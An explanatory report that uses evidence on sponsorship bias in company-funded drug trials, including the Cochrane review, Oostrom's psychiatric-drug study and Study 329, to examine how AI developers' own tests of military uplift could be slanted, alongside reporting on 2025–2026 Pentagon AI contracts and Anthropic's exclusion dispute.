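# Company-funded drug trials and FDA review as a precedent for AI developers' own tests of military uplift

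## Why compare AI developers' risk tests with drug company trials?

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company must supply the evidence itself, so it designs and pays for clinical trials, which test the drug in people, and reports the results. Researchers have known for decades that company-funded trials tend to produce results that favor the company's drug. Safeguards against this include FDA review, public registration of trial plans, and committees of outside experts who monitor the results as they come in.

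AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now run tests that share some features with drug trials. They try to find out how much a model would help someone do harm, and the results affect whether and how they release it. Some developers also sell their models to armed forces, so they have to judge how much military capability a model gives to strangers while selling military capability to a defense ministry. There is little direct evidence on how this affects the tests, but a great deal on how drug companies' commercial interests affect their trials.

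### From laboratory to pharmacy

Drug development begins with laboratory and animal tests. Before testing a drug in people, the sponsor (the company or body that starts, pays for and is responsible for a trial, usually the drug's maker) files an application with the FDA. It contains the animal data, manufacturing details and a protocol, or written plan, for each study. A team of FDA specialists, including a physician, a statistician and a chemist, then has 30 days to review it. According to FDA's *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research, reviewers rarely block a trial outright. More often they send comments meant to improve it, which the sponsor can ignore as long as the trial meets federal standards.

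Drugs go through three phases of trials before approval. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose the body tolerates. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients with the disease and can last two years. These studies add safety data and help researchers design the next phase, but they are too small to show whether the drug helps. In phase 3, the sponsor tries to show a benefit in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs get through the first phase, 33% through the second and 25 to 30% through the third. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that start trials get through all three phases. MedShadow, a nonprofit health publisher, puts the odds at about one in eight. By either estimate, most drugs fail, many after years of spending.

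The usual design for phase 3 is the randomized controlled trial, which assigns participants by chance to the thing being tested or to a comparison, so that the groups differ only in what they receive. Suppose a company has a new pill for high blood pressure. Half the patients, chosen at random, get the pill, and the rest form a control group. BrightFocus' *Phases of Clinical Trials* explains that the control group receives either the current standard treatment or a placebo, a dummy with no active ingredient. If doctors chose who got the pill, they might give it to the healthier patients, which would make it look better than it is. Many trials are also blinded, meaning that patients, doctors or both do not know who is taking what, so their hopes cannot bias what they report.

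The sponsor also has to choose an endpoint, the outcome by which researchers judge the trial. For the blood pressure pill, it could be the average fall in pressure after twelve weeks or the number of strokes over five years. The fall in pressure is quick and cheap to measure, but the number of strokes is closer to what patients care about, and a pill could do well on one and poorly on the other.

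Drug companies pay for most trials of new drugs. Smartsheet's *Understanding the Phases of Clinical Trials*, a software vendor's guide, repeats a 2007 estimate that corporate sponsors provided almost 75 percent of the funding for clinical trials in the United States. That figure is old and second-hand, but the reasons for the arrangement still hold. The maker bears the burden of proof, and the FDA's general rule is that it needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before it applies to sell the drug. The maker also owns the compound, knows how to manufacture it, and will profit if it works. If a public body ran the trials instead, taxpayers would pay for all the failures, and an official would have to decide which candidates deserved a test. So the maker runs the trials, with what the FDA calls "wide latitude" over their design.

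### What an uplift test measures

In AI safety work, uplift means how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with other available tools. Productivity researchers use the word for any gain in human performance from AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes both uses and adds that whether a gain is good or bad "depends on who benefits and to what end." Much of the discussion concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Military uplift is uplift in conventional military tasks such as planning, targeting or weapons development.

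In a harmless example of such a test, eighty volunteers with no training in logistics each plan how to get food, water and tents from two depots to five flood-relief camps within three days, using twelve trucks. Forty of them, chosen at random, use a spreadsheet and web search, and the other forty use those tools plus the model. Everyone has three hours. A computer simulation then runs each plan, and the endpoint is whether every delivery arrives on time. If 12 of the 40 plans made without the model succeed (30%) and 22 of the 40 made with it succeed (55%), the uplift is the difference, 25 percentage points.

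Suppose the comparison group had also had last year's model, which anyone can already use, and 18 of its 40 plans had succeeded (45%). The uplift would drop to 10 points, even though the new model and the task were the same, and chance could easily produce a gap that size with groups this small. Both comparisons are valid. The first shows what the new model adds to a web search, and the second what its release would add when people already have chatbots. Whoever chooses the comparison can therefore strongly influence the result, as can whoever chooses the volunteers, the time limit or the pass mark.

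AI developers' tests can only partly copy the blinding used in drug trials. Volunteers will almost certainly know whether they are using a chatbot, but graders can score the plans without knowing which group produced them.

### Who designs, who holds the data, who decides

In both fields, the company that profits from the product designs the test, holds the data and writes the report, for similar practical reasons. Before release, only the developer has the model, so outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was funded by Los Alamos National Laboratory but still relied on OpenAI for access to the models.

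An AI developer's test for uplift is more like a drug company's test for side effects than its test of whether the drug works. A drug company wants to find an effect when it tests whether a pill lowers blood pressure, and wants to find none when it looks for liver damage. A developer that tests for uplift before a public release also wants to find none, so a result of "no clear difference" suits it.

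Drug companies measure the risks of their products, but the FDA decides how much harm is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI developers now do both, including for military uses, even though they have a stake in deployment. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr distinguished studying a risk, which experts can do, from choosing the threshold above which somebody must act. He thought that in a democracy, elected representatives and regulators should set that threshold, not technologists.

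They worry mainly that unreliable AI inside weapons and critical infrastructure will fail and kill people, rather than about uplift, and they are scornful of much of what is called AI safety. Their point about thresholds still holds, and a source with quite different sympathies partly supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine companies, found that the companies' published safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

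### When the hazard is also the product

An AI developer looks like a drug company with a looser regulator, but military sales add a problem that has no good parallel in medicine. A drug's benefit and harm are usually separate endpoints, so a company can want a large effect on blood pressure and a small one on the liver. In the military case, the same endpoint measures both. If a model raises untrained planners' scores from 30% to 55%, the result is a warning about what strangers could do with the model, but it also helps the developer sell the model to a military that wants the same improvement for its officers.

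AI developers' contracts with the Pentagon explicitly make military usefulness a selling point. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained by suing the US government. In July 2025 agreements, four developers committed to building prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making," for uses including warfighting, intelligence and logistics. Public versions of a model refuse some requests as a safety measure, but the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates," according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

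A developer can coherently sell a capability to one buyer and keep it from others, as pharmacies do with morphine. The problem is measurement, because the developer has a reason to report little uplift to the public and a great deal to the ministry. Removing a dangerous capability from the model would be the surest remedy, but it would also spoil the product. The two reporting pressures would check each other if both audiences saw the same test, since a company that publicly called its model useless for planning could expect a procurement officer to quote the claim back. That check is weak if the tests behind the sale are secret or the public report omits conventional military tasks.

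After a drug is approved, its maker can follow patients for side effects. When a military buys an AI model, the military holds the comparable data, and the developer may have no idea how the model was used. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

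### Which developers sell to the military

Most large developers once stayed out of military work. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, recalls in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the company banned all military use when she joined in 2021 and dropped the ban in 2024. She considers the policies that replaced such bans deliberately vague, to keep company leaders' options open. By 2026 Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had also reversed earlier bans, according to the Future of Life Institute, and xAI and the French developer Mistral were seeking defense partners. The four developers with the July 2025 contracts, each worth up to $200 million, were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The list has since changed. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 press release from the War Department (the Trump administration's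 name for the Defense Department), names eight companies whose technology will run on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX now includes xAI, as Senator Warren's office noted in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). On unclassified systems, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on August 31 on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that ChatGPT Mil is for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, which is similar to the relief-convoy exercise.

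Anthropic is missing from the newer lists because it and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms. It was willing to sell to the military, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses." According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic refused on February 26, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared its model Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products off its systems within 180 days. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, maintained that the label covers only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, so most customers would be unaffected. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*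 (2026) cites an under secretary of defense who told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September 10.

Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In late August a federal judge in California ruled for the company, as Reuters reported in *US Judge Blocks Pentagon's Blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2-1 to uphold the exclusion under the other law, a 2018 statute on procurement security. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear that case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three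 major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided, and the exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

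## Do company-funded drug trials report better results?

Researchers largely agree that published trials favor a drug more often when its maker paid for them, but they disagree about why. The funding may distort the results, or companies may choose to run trials that they have good reason to expect will favor their drugs.

### Counting favorable results

The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Andreas Lundh and four colleagues gathered 75 papers for the review, which compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

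Lundh's group used a risk ratio, which is how often something happens in one group divided by how often it happens in another. Statisticians call this "risk" even when the event is a good one. *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* (Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues, 2024) covered 1,533 randomized trials from three leading medical journals. The main result was positive in 82% of the trials with industry funding and 54% of those without. Dividing 82 by 54 gives a risk ratio of 1.5, where 1 would mean no difference. Some researchers instead report an odds ratio, which divides one group's successes per failure by the other's and tends to make the difference look larger. For these trials, the odds ratio is 3.9.

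The Cochrane reviewers' main estimates compare company-funded studies with all others:

| Outcome | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable efficacy results | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favorable harms results | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
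| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

Company-funded studies reported favorable efficacy results 27% more often, and the reviewers rated the evidence for this as moderate in quality. Their conclusions were favorable 34% more often, though the evidence for this difference was weaker. The 0.83 means that conclusions in company-funded studies were less likely to match the studies' own data, so a doctor who reads only the conclusions may get too favorable an impression of the drug. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen, Chen and colleagues, 2003) had earlier found that the odds of a favorable conclusion were about five times as high with for-profit funding as with nonprofit funding, and neither the size of the treatment effect nor the side effects seemed to account for the difference.

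Among trials with company funding, favorable results seem more common when industry is the only funder. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports favorable results in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding.

Military uplift is a harm, so the row on harms is the most relevant to AI developers, and its result is inconclusive. A ratio of 1.37 would mean that company-funded studies reported reassuring safety results more often, but the interval runs from 0.64 (about a third less often) to 2.93 (almost three times as often). Only four papers contributed, and the reviewers rated this evidence as very low in quality. The data are compatible with a large bias in either direction, so the reviewers' description of the harms results as "similar" is too strong. An earlier version of the review reported that company-funded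 studies were less likely to find harms, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* repeats that claim, but the 2017 figures do not support it.

Stronger evidence about harms comes from outside medicine. In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, one of Lundh's co-authors, described finding with a colleague that literature reviews sponsored by the tobacco industry were almost 90 times more likely than others to conclude that secondhand smoke was not harmful. Those were reviews rather than trials, and tobacco companies are about the worst case, so the number cannot fill the gap in the drug evidence.

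### Better drugs and weaker rivals

Higher success rates in company-funded trials don't prove bias. By the time a company pays for a large trial, it has dropped most of its weak candidates, while a university may be testing an old, cheap drug with little evidence that it will work. The company's trials would then succeed more often even if everyone ran perfect trials. They would also succeed more often if the company compared its drug with a placebo while the university compared the same drug with the best existing treatment. Hughes and colleagues found that industry-funded trials were more likely to include a placebo.

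Both things happen, at least in psychiatry. The economist Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, collected trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and found that companies tended to fund more effective drugs than governments and academics did. In her online appendix, Oostrom adds that a drug faced weaker competitors when its maker paid. She rated the competitors by how well they did in other trials, and they came out 0.13 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely results are spread, and it lets researchers put different rating scales on a common footing.)

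Whether a weak comparator counts as bias depends partly on how bias is defined. The trial correctly measures how a drug performs against that comparator, but a patient choosing between two drugs needs to know how those two compare. Similarly, in the relief-convoy example, a stronger comparison group reduced the measured uplift even though nobody had cheated.

Trials that compare two companies' drugs avoid part of the problem, because each company has a promising product. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined such trials for statins, which lower cholesterol. Among the industry-funded trials, the odds of a result favoring the test drug were 20 times as high when that drug's maker had paid. The confidence interval runs from 4 to 93, so the estimate is very imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain its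 direction. AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary for family doctors of an earlier version of the Cochrane review, gives a risk ratio of 4.64 from two papers that made this kind of comparison. If each of two rival drugs tends to win when its own maker pays, the quality of the drugs alone cannot explain the results.

### The same drugs under different funders

Oostrom's main contribution is to hold the drugs constant by comparing only trials of the same drug combination. She could do this because researchers often test the same combination more than once, with different funders.

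Her simplest example is the comparison of Effexor, an antidepressant that Wyeth introduced in 1993, with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. All seventeen were randomized and double-blind and used the same standard outcomes. Every trial compared the same two drugs, so better drugs or weaker comparators cannot explain the difference. The difference could still be due to chance, because only three trials had other funding. If Effexor's thirteen wins were spread at random among the seventeen trials, the three without Wyeth's funding would include at most one win about 12% of the time.

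Oostrom therefore needed many more drug combinations. She built on the lists of two earlier teams that had tried to collect every double-blind trial of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. Her main analysis covers 509 published trials with 1,215 arms (groups of patients who receive the same treatment). She counted an arm as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer had funded the trial, employed an author, supplied the data through its website, or appeared in an author's declared conflicts of interest. For antidepressants, the outcome was the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, usually after eight weeks.

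When the maker of paroxetine (sold as Paxil) sponsored trials against a placebo, 47% of patients on the drug improved and 31% of those on the placebo did, a gap of 16 points. Without the maker's involvement, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The 14-point difference between these gaps is the estimated sponsorship effect for paroxetine against a placebo, meaning the part of the drug's reported results that is due to its maker funding the trial. This estimate is fragile too, because there was only one unsponsored placebo-controlled trial of paroxetine. But the difference favored the sponsored drug in four of the five placebo comparisons, in 18 of 25 comparisons between antidepressants, and in 9 of 12 between antipsychotics.

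To combine them all, Oostrom fitted a regression that can be written roughly as

efficacy of an arm = β × sponsored + constant for that drug in that pairing + controls + error

where "sponsored" is 1 or 0. The constant absorbs whatever is generally true of Effexor when it faces Prozac, so β captures only what changes with the funder. The controls are the publication date and the type of rating scale. She estimated β at 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.27.

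The average arm beat the placebo, or the least effective drug in its pairing, by only 0.35 standard deviations, so the effect of sponsorship was about half the typical difference between treatments. Sponsorship also raised a drug's chance of showing a statistically significant advantage by 10 percentage points from a base of 24%, and its chance of being the best drug in the trial by 28 points from a base of 39%.

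Timing could also explain the effect, since companies usually test a drug early in its life. A drug that reached the market partly through lucky results will look worse when others test it later, whoever pays. Oostrom checked this by adjusting for the years since approval and, separately, by dropping every trial from before approval. Either way, the estimate fell only to about 0.14. It fell further, to 0.10, when she gave large trials more weight, which suggests that small trials account for much of the effect. For antipsychotics alone, the estimate was 0.09 and could have been due to chance.

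The effect was largest where two companies had opposing interests. Oostrom found an effect of 0.25 on a base of 0.30 when she compared industry-funded trials only with one another. The effect was 0.16 on a base of 0.41 when at least one trial in a pairing had no company involvement. One would expect this if each company's funding shifts results in favor of its own drug.

### Missing trials or slanted designs?

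Oostrom considered two explanations. Sponsors might design or run trials in ways that help their drug, or they might withhold unfavorable results, so that favorable ones are published more often. This second effect is called publication bias.

To test whether trial design explained the sponsorship effect, she adjusted for each trial's size, length and dose, and for the patients' age, sex, initial severity and dropout rate. The estimate fell only from 0.17 to 0.16. She also used these features to predict how well each drug should do, in case companies had picked conditions that suited their own product. This explained about 4% of the effect, but the interval extends to 45%, so the features could still account for almost half of it.

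To examine the role of publication, she used data on 77 unpublished trials. Among sponsored arms, those with better results were clearly more likely to be published, while among unsponsored arms the link was weak. Adding the 77 trials cut the sponsorship effect by 20%. But many more trials must be missing. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23%, or about one in four, had results in her data. If each of the 77 represents four unpublished trials, the effect falls by about 50%. If there are three missing trials for every trial in the sample, published or not, it falls by about 90%.

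Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the effect. This is plausible and fits her finding that the effect shrank after medical journals began to require trial registration in 2005. But the 90% figure comes from counting each unpublished trial 19 times, which assumes that the trials nobody can see resemble the ones she found. She calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise. Of the three figures, only the 20% does not depend on a guess about missing trials.

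Her data have other limits. All the drugs are psychiatric, and a clinician scores the patient's condition, which leaves more room for judgment than a blood test does. But it is hard to predict who will respond to these drugs, which may make it harder for companies to design a favorable trial than in other fields. About 86% of the arms for which she had an approval date came after FDA approval, when companies often run trials to support marketing, so the results apply less to the evidence that wins approval. She could not observe how closely staff monitored patients, how willing patients were to keep taking the pills, or what other illnesses they had. She measured only how well the drugs worked, so her study does not help answer the question about harms.

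### Why quality checklists miss it

Reviewers of medical evidence normally use a checklist for each trial. They check whether the order of assignment was random, whether staff could have guessed the next patient's group, whether the trial was blinded, how many patients dropped out, and whether the report left out any outcomes. The Cochrane reviewers found no difference between company-funded studies and others on most of these points, but the company-funded studies did better on blinding.

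Bero's explanation at the National Academies workshop was that regulation often makes the methods of drug trials alike. A checklist also covers only one trial at a time, so it cannot reveal a second trial that the company never published. A weak comparator does not count as a flaw if the trial is otherwise sound. When the Cochrane review came out, Bero complained that no standard tool counted industry sponsorship itself as a risk of bias (Medical Xpress, 2017).

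A study of software found a different pattern. *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* (Kakazu, Assis and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 comparisons from trials of online programs and apps for insomnia. It found no link between the developer's involvement and the size of the benefit, but trials with such involvement more often scored low on a standard quality scale. One possible explanation is that drug companies' good methods come from regulation and their experience with it, and that the younger software industry does not have such methods yet. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, and only one of the 28 comparisons came from a paper whose authors all belonged to the company.

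### The case that the concern is overstated

Hughes and colleagues think doctors have become too suspicious of industry-funded trials. In their sample, these trials were more often double-blind, and 78% of them had posted results on the public registry, compared with 41% of the others. They want readers to judge a trial by its methods and ignore who paid for it. That is reasonable advice for a single trial, but readers can't apply it to trials that were never published, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on those. The industry-funded trials in their sample also relied more often on surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure instead of strokes.

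Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, goes further and wants to drop the idea of funding bias altogether. Cochrane defines bias as a systematic error in results, and he argues that nobody has shown a clear mechanism by which industry money produces one. He has a point about the definition, because if every published trial is sound and the disappointing ones go unpublished, no individual trial contains an error. But a doctor who averages the published trials will still overrate the drug, and Oostrom's evidence on publication provides a mechanism for at least one field of medicine.

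Rufato, Prado and colleagues (2026), in *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain*, studied 430 trials of painkillers after wisdom tooth removal and found no significant association between sponsorship and positive results. They take this as a sign that sponsored and unsponsored trials are comparably reliable, but their data don't establish this. Results were statistically significant in 87% of the sponsored trials and 78% of those that were clearly unsponsored, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance when those two groups are compared alone. The published analysis divides the trials into four categories, the largest of which is the 42% that did not report their funding. The gap may not be due to bias, however, since most of the sponsored trials used a placebo and far fewer of the unsponsored ones did.

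The best evidence for the skeptics comes from Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*. Like Oostrom, they compared similar trials, using 264 meta-analyses that each pooled trials of a treatment. Within each meta-analysis, they divided the odds ratio from commercially funded trials by the odds ratio from the rest, so a result below 1 means that treatments looked better in the commercial trials. Across 2,725 trials, the average was 0.95, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.06. The difference is not statistically clear, and the estimated effect is far smaller than Oostrom's result might suggest. This may be because psychiatry is unusual, or because sorting trials by whether they had any commercial money blurs the effect of one company's interest in one drug. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated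 Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, a conference presentation by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, reported a ratio of 0.90, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.96, but this was a preliminary result from only one of 17 datasets in a larger project.

The 0.95 also combines two kinds of study. Those that recorded only who paid averaged 1.06, which gives no sign of exaggeration. Those that rated the risk that the funder could influence the trial averaged 0.88, so treatments looked about 12% better where that risk was high. Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this split in advance but say the result needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, control over a trial matters more than payment for it. An AI developer has about as much control over its own uplift test as a funder can have, although before a public release it hopes for a small effect, whereas a drug company hopes for a large one.

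## How does a sponsor's interest get into the results?

A sponsor decides what to ask, what to compare the drug with, whom to enroll, which endpoint to use, how to analyze the data, whether to publish and how to word the paper. Its interest can affect any of these decisions, and in most cases the reported numbers can all still be true. The main exceptions are the analysis, where a correctly calculated figure can lose its meaning, and the count of side effects, which can be wrong.

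Study 329, a trial of paroxetine (Paxil) in teenagers, illustrates most of these routes. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran it in the 1990s. In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and 21 co-authors reported in a journal that the drug was effective and safe. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzed the original data and concluded that the drug was neither.

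### Before the first patient enrolls

Companies mostly ask questions whose answers could help sell a product. Hughes and colleagues found that industry-funded trials in their sample were more often about heart disease or cancer than other trials were, and less often about infections. They also think companies are less likely to test treatments under everyday clinical conditions. As a result, doctors have a lot of evidence on some questions and little on others, even when the individual trials are sound.

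The comparator's dose matters as well as the choice of comparator. A rival drug works badly if the dose is too low and causes more side effects if it is too high. Study 329 compared paroxetine with a placebo and with imipramine, an older antidepressant. Over the first four weeks, doctors raised every patient to 20 mg of paroxetine or 200 mg of imipramine, even if the patient was already getting better. They could then raise the imipramine dose to 300 mg. Le Noury's group called this a high dose and found heart problems among the patients who took imipramine. Whatever the reason for the dose, it made paroxetine look safer than a lower imipramine dose would have.

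The sponsor also decides who may take part. Study 329 excluded teenagers who had a definite plan for suicide, had attempted it during their current depression, or had ever attempted it by overdose. This is easy to defend ethically, since a third of the patients would get a placebo. But it also made suicidal behavior less likely to appear in the trial, and the results provide little evidence about the teenagers it left out. Another rule excluded anyone who had taken a full course of an antidepressant in the previous six months, which may have removed some patients whom such drugs had just failed to help. The company did not, however, use a placebo lead-in, a common preliminary stage in which everyone takes a placebo and those who improve quickly are dropped from the trial.

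### Choosing the endpoint and the analysis

A sponsor can choose a convenient endpoint before the trial begins and report it accurately. It can also report a different endpoint from the one it named beforehand, which is called outcome switching.

For Study 329, the company had named two main endpoints. One was the average fall in patients' scores on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning that their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. The protocol treated a 4-point difference between drug and placebo as large enough to matter clinically. After eight weeks, scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on the placebo, so paroxetine's advantage over the placebo was 1.6 points. The p-value for the differences among the groups was 0.20, above the usual cutoff of 0.05 for statistical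 significance. Differences at least this large would turn up about one time in five if the treatments were equally good.

Neither main endpoint showed a significant benefit. Le Noury's group found that the only outcomes the 2001 article reported as significant were four that did not appear in the protocol. The company's internal report had compared the groups on 28 outcomes. If paroxetine did nothing and the 28 outcomes were independent of one another, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

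1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.76

or about 76%. Measures of depression overlap, so the real chance was lower, but it was still well above 5%. According to the company's report, the four outcomes came from an analysis plan that staff wrote about two months before they learned which patients had taken what. Le Noury's group repeatedly asked GSK for documents to support this and received none.

The company also skipped a step in the analysis. The protocol called for an overall test of all three groups, and allowed comparisons between pairs of groups only if that test was significant. The company's report and the article gave results for pairs without mentioning the overall test. Le Noury's group ran the overall test and found no significant difference among the groups.

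A sponsor can also change how it handles missing data from patients who drop out. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine (Pristiq) that the FDA judged negative. The company published them only as a single combined article with a significant result. The main planned method replaced a dropout's missing scores with the last one recorded, but the company's article relied on a statistical model that uses all the recorded scores. When Turner's group combined the two trials using the planned method, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.28, so combining the trials would not have produced a significant result on its own. The company's article did give the separate, nonsignificant results, starting on the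 fifth page of its results section.

The second method is arguably better, and Le Noury's group says so about models of this kind. But a sponsor that can choose between two reasonable methods after seeing the data has two chances to get a favorable result. The arithmetic is correct with either method, but a p-value is valid only if the researchers would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

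### Trials that never reach a journal

Oostrom had to guess how many antidepressant trials were missing from her data. The FDA's files remove most of that guesswork for trials that companies run before approval. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in an application, state its methods in advance, and later hand over the raw data. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these files with what doctors could read in journals. Erick Turner, who led both antidepressant studies, once reviewed drugs for the FDA.

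The 2008 study covered 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. Turner's group took every randomized, double-blind trial in the files that compared one of them with a placebo as a short-term treatment for depression, a total of 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They then looked for a journal article on each trial. If they found none, they contacted the company, eventually by certified letter with a deadline.

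| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Article agrees with FDA | Article presents trial as positive, against FDA's judgment | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all the articles would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. The eleven articles that conflicted with the FDA's judgment all presented a favorable result as the main one in place of the planned endpoint. Two of them reported the planned endpoint as a secondary result, and nine left it out.

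Leaving out the weaker trials raises the average published effect, even if every published figure is correct. Suppose a company runs six equally large trials of a pill and finds effects of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 standard deviations. The average is 1.8 ÷ 6 = 0.30. If the company publishes only the best three, the average becomes 1.3 ÷ 3 = 0.43, and readers will overestimate the pill's effect by more than 40%.

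The real figures follow the same pattern. In the FDA's data, the average effect was 0.37 in the published trials, 0.15 in the unpublished ones, and 0.31 across all of them. The average in the journal articles was 0.41, about a third higher than the full FDA figure. Leaving out the unpublished trials accounts for roughly 0.06 of that 0.10 difference, and the way companies and authors wrote up the published ones accounts for the other 0.04. The articles overstated the effect of every one of the 12 drugs, by between 11% and 69%.

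This is about the best evidence there is on publication bias, because Turner's group had a nearly complete list of the trials, but it has limits. When the group pooled each drug's trials, every drug beat the placebo, so the journals exaggerated a real benefit. The group could not tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them. It excluded articles that covered several trials, so it probably counted as unpublished some trials that had appeared in some form. All 74 were company trials, so the study cannot show whether universities would have behaved better. It also looked only at benefits, so it would not have caught hidden harms like those of the painkiller Vioxx.

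The 2022 update applied the same method to 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and the companies published all of those accurately. Of the other 15, the companies published seven (47%) as failures, compared with 11% for the older drugs on a slightly revised count. Six never appeared in journals, and the remaining two were the desvenlafaxine trials. The average effect was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, a gap of 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

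The remaining gap came entirely from two of the four drugs. For vilazodone (Viibryd), five negative trials went unpublished and only two positive ones appeared, which raised the apparent effect size from 0.16 to 0.28. For the two newest drugs, the published results matched the FDA's almost exactly. Reporting probably improved, but four drugs are a small sample, and the newer trials were about three times as large as the older ones, which may have made them harder to ignore.

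The gap disappeared when Turner's group counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, with both sources giving an effect of 0.33. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the FDA approves doses that did well in trials. Leaving out the other doses removes many of the disappointing results that a company would have had a reason to hide.

Publication bias also occurs outside psychiatry. Governments stockpiled Roche's flu drug Tamiflu after early company trials suggested that it prevented serious complications. According to Hughes and colleagues, a Cochrane review later found that 60% of the patient data from the large placebo-controlled treatment trials had never been published. The drug looked less effective against complications when those data were included.

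### How the result is worded

Someone has to label each side effect before researchers can count it. For about a third of the patients in Study 329, Le Noury's group had the original forms on which doctors recorded what happened. *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System* explains that the group used these forms to reclassify as suicidality some events that the company had put under milder headings such as "mood lability." If the new labels are right, the original count of suicidal events was wrong, which is worse than an accurate count from a badly chosen trial.

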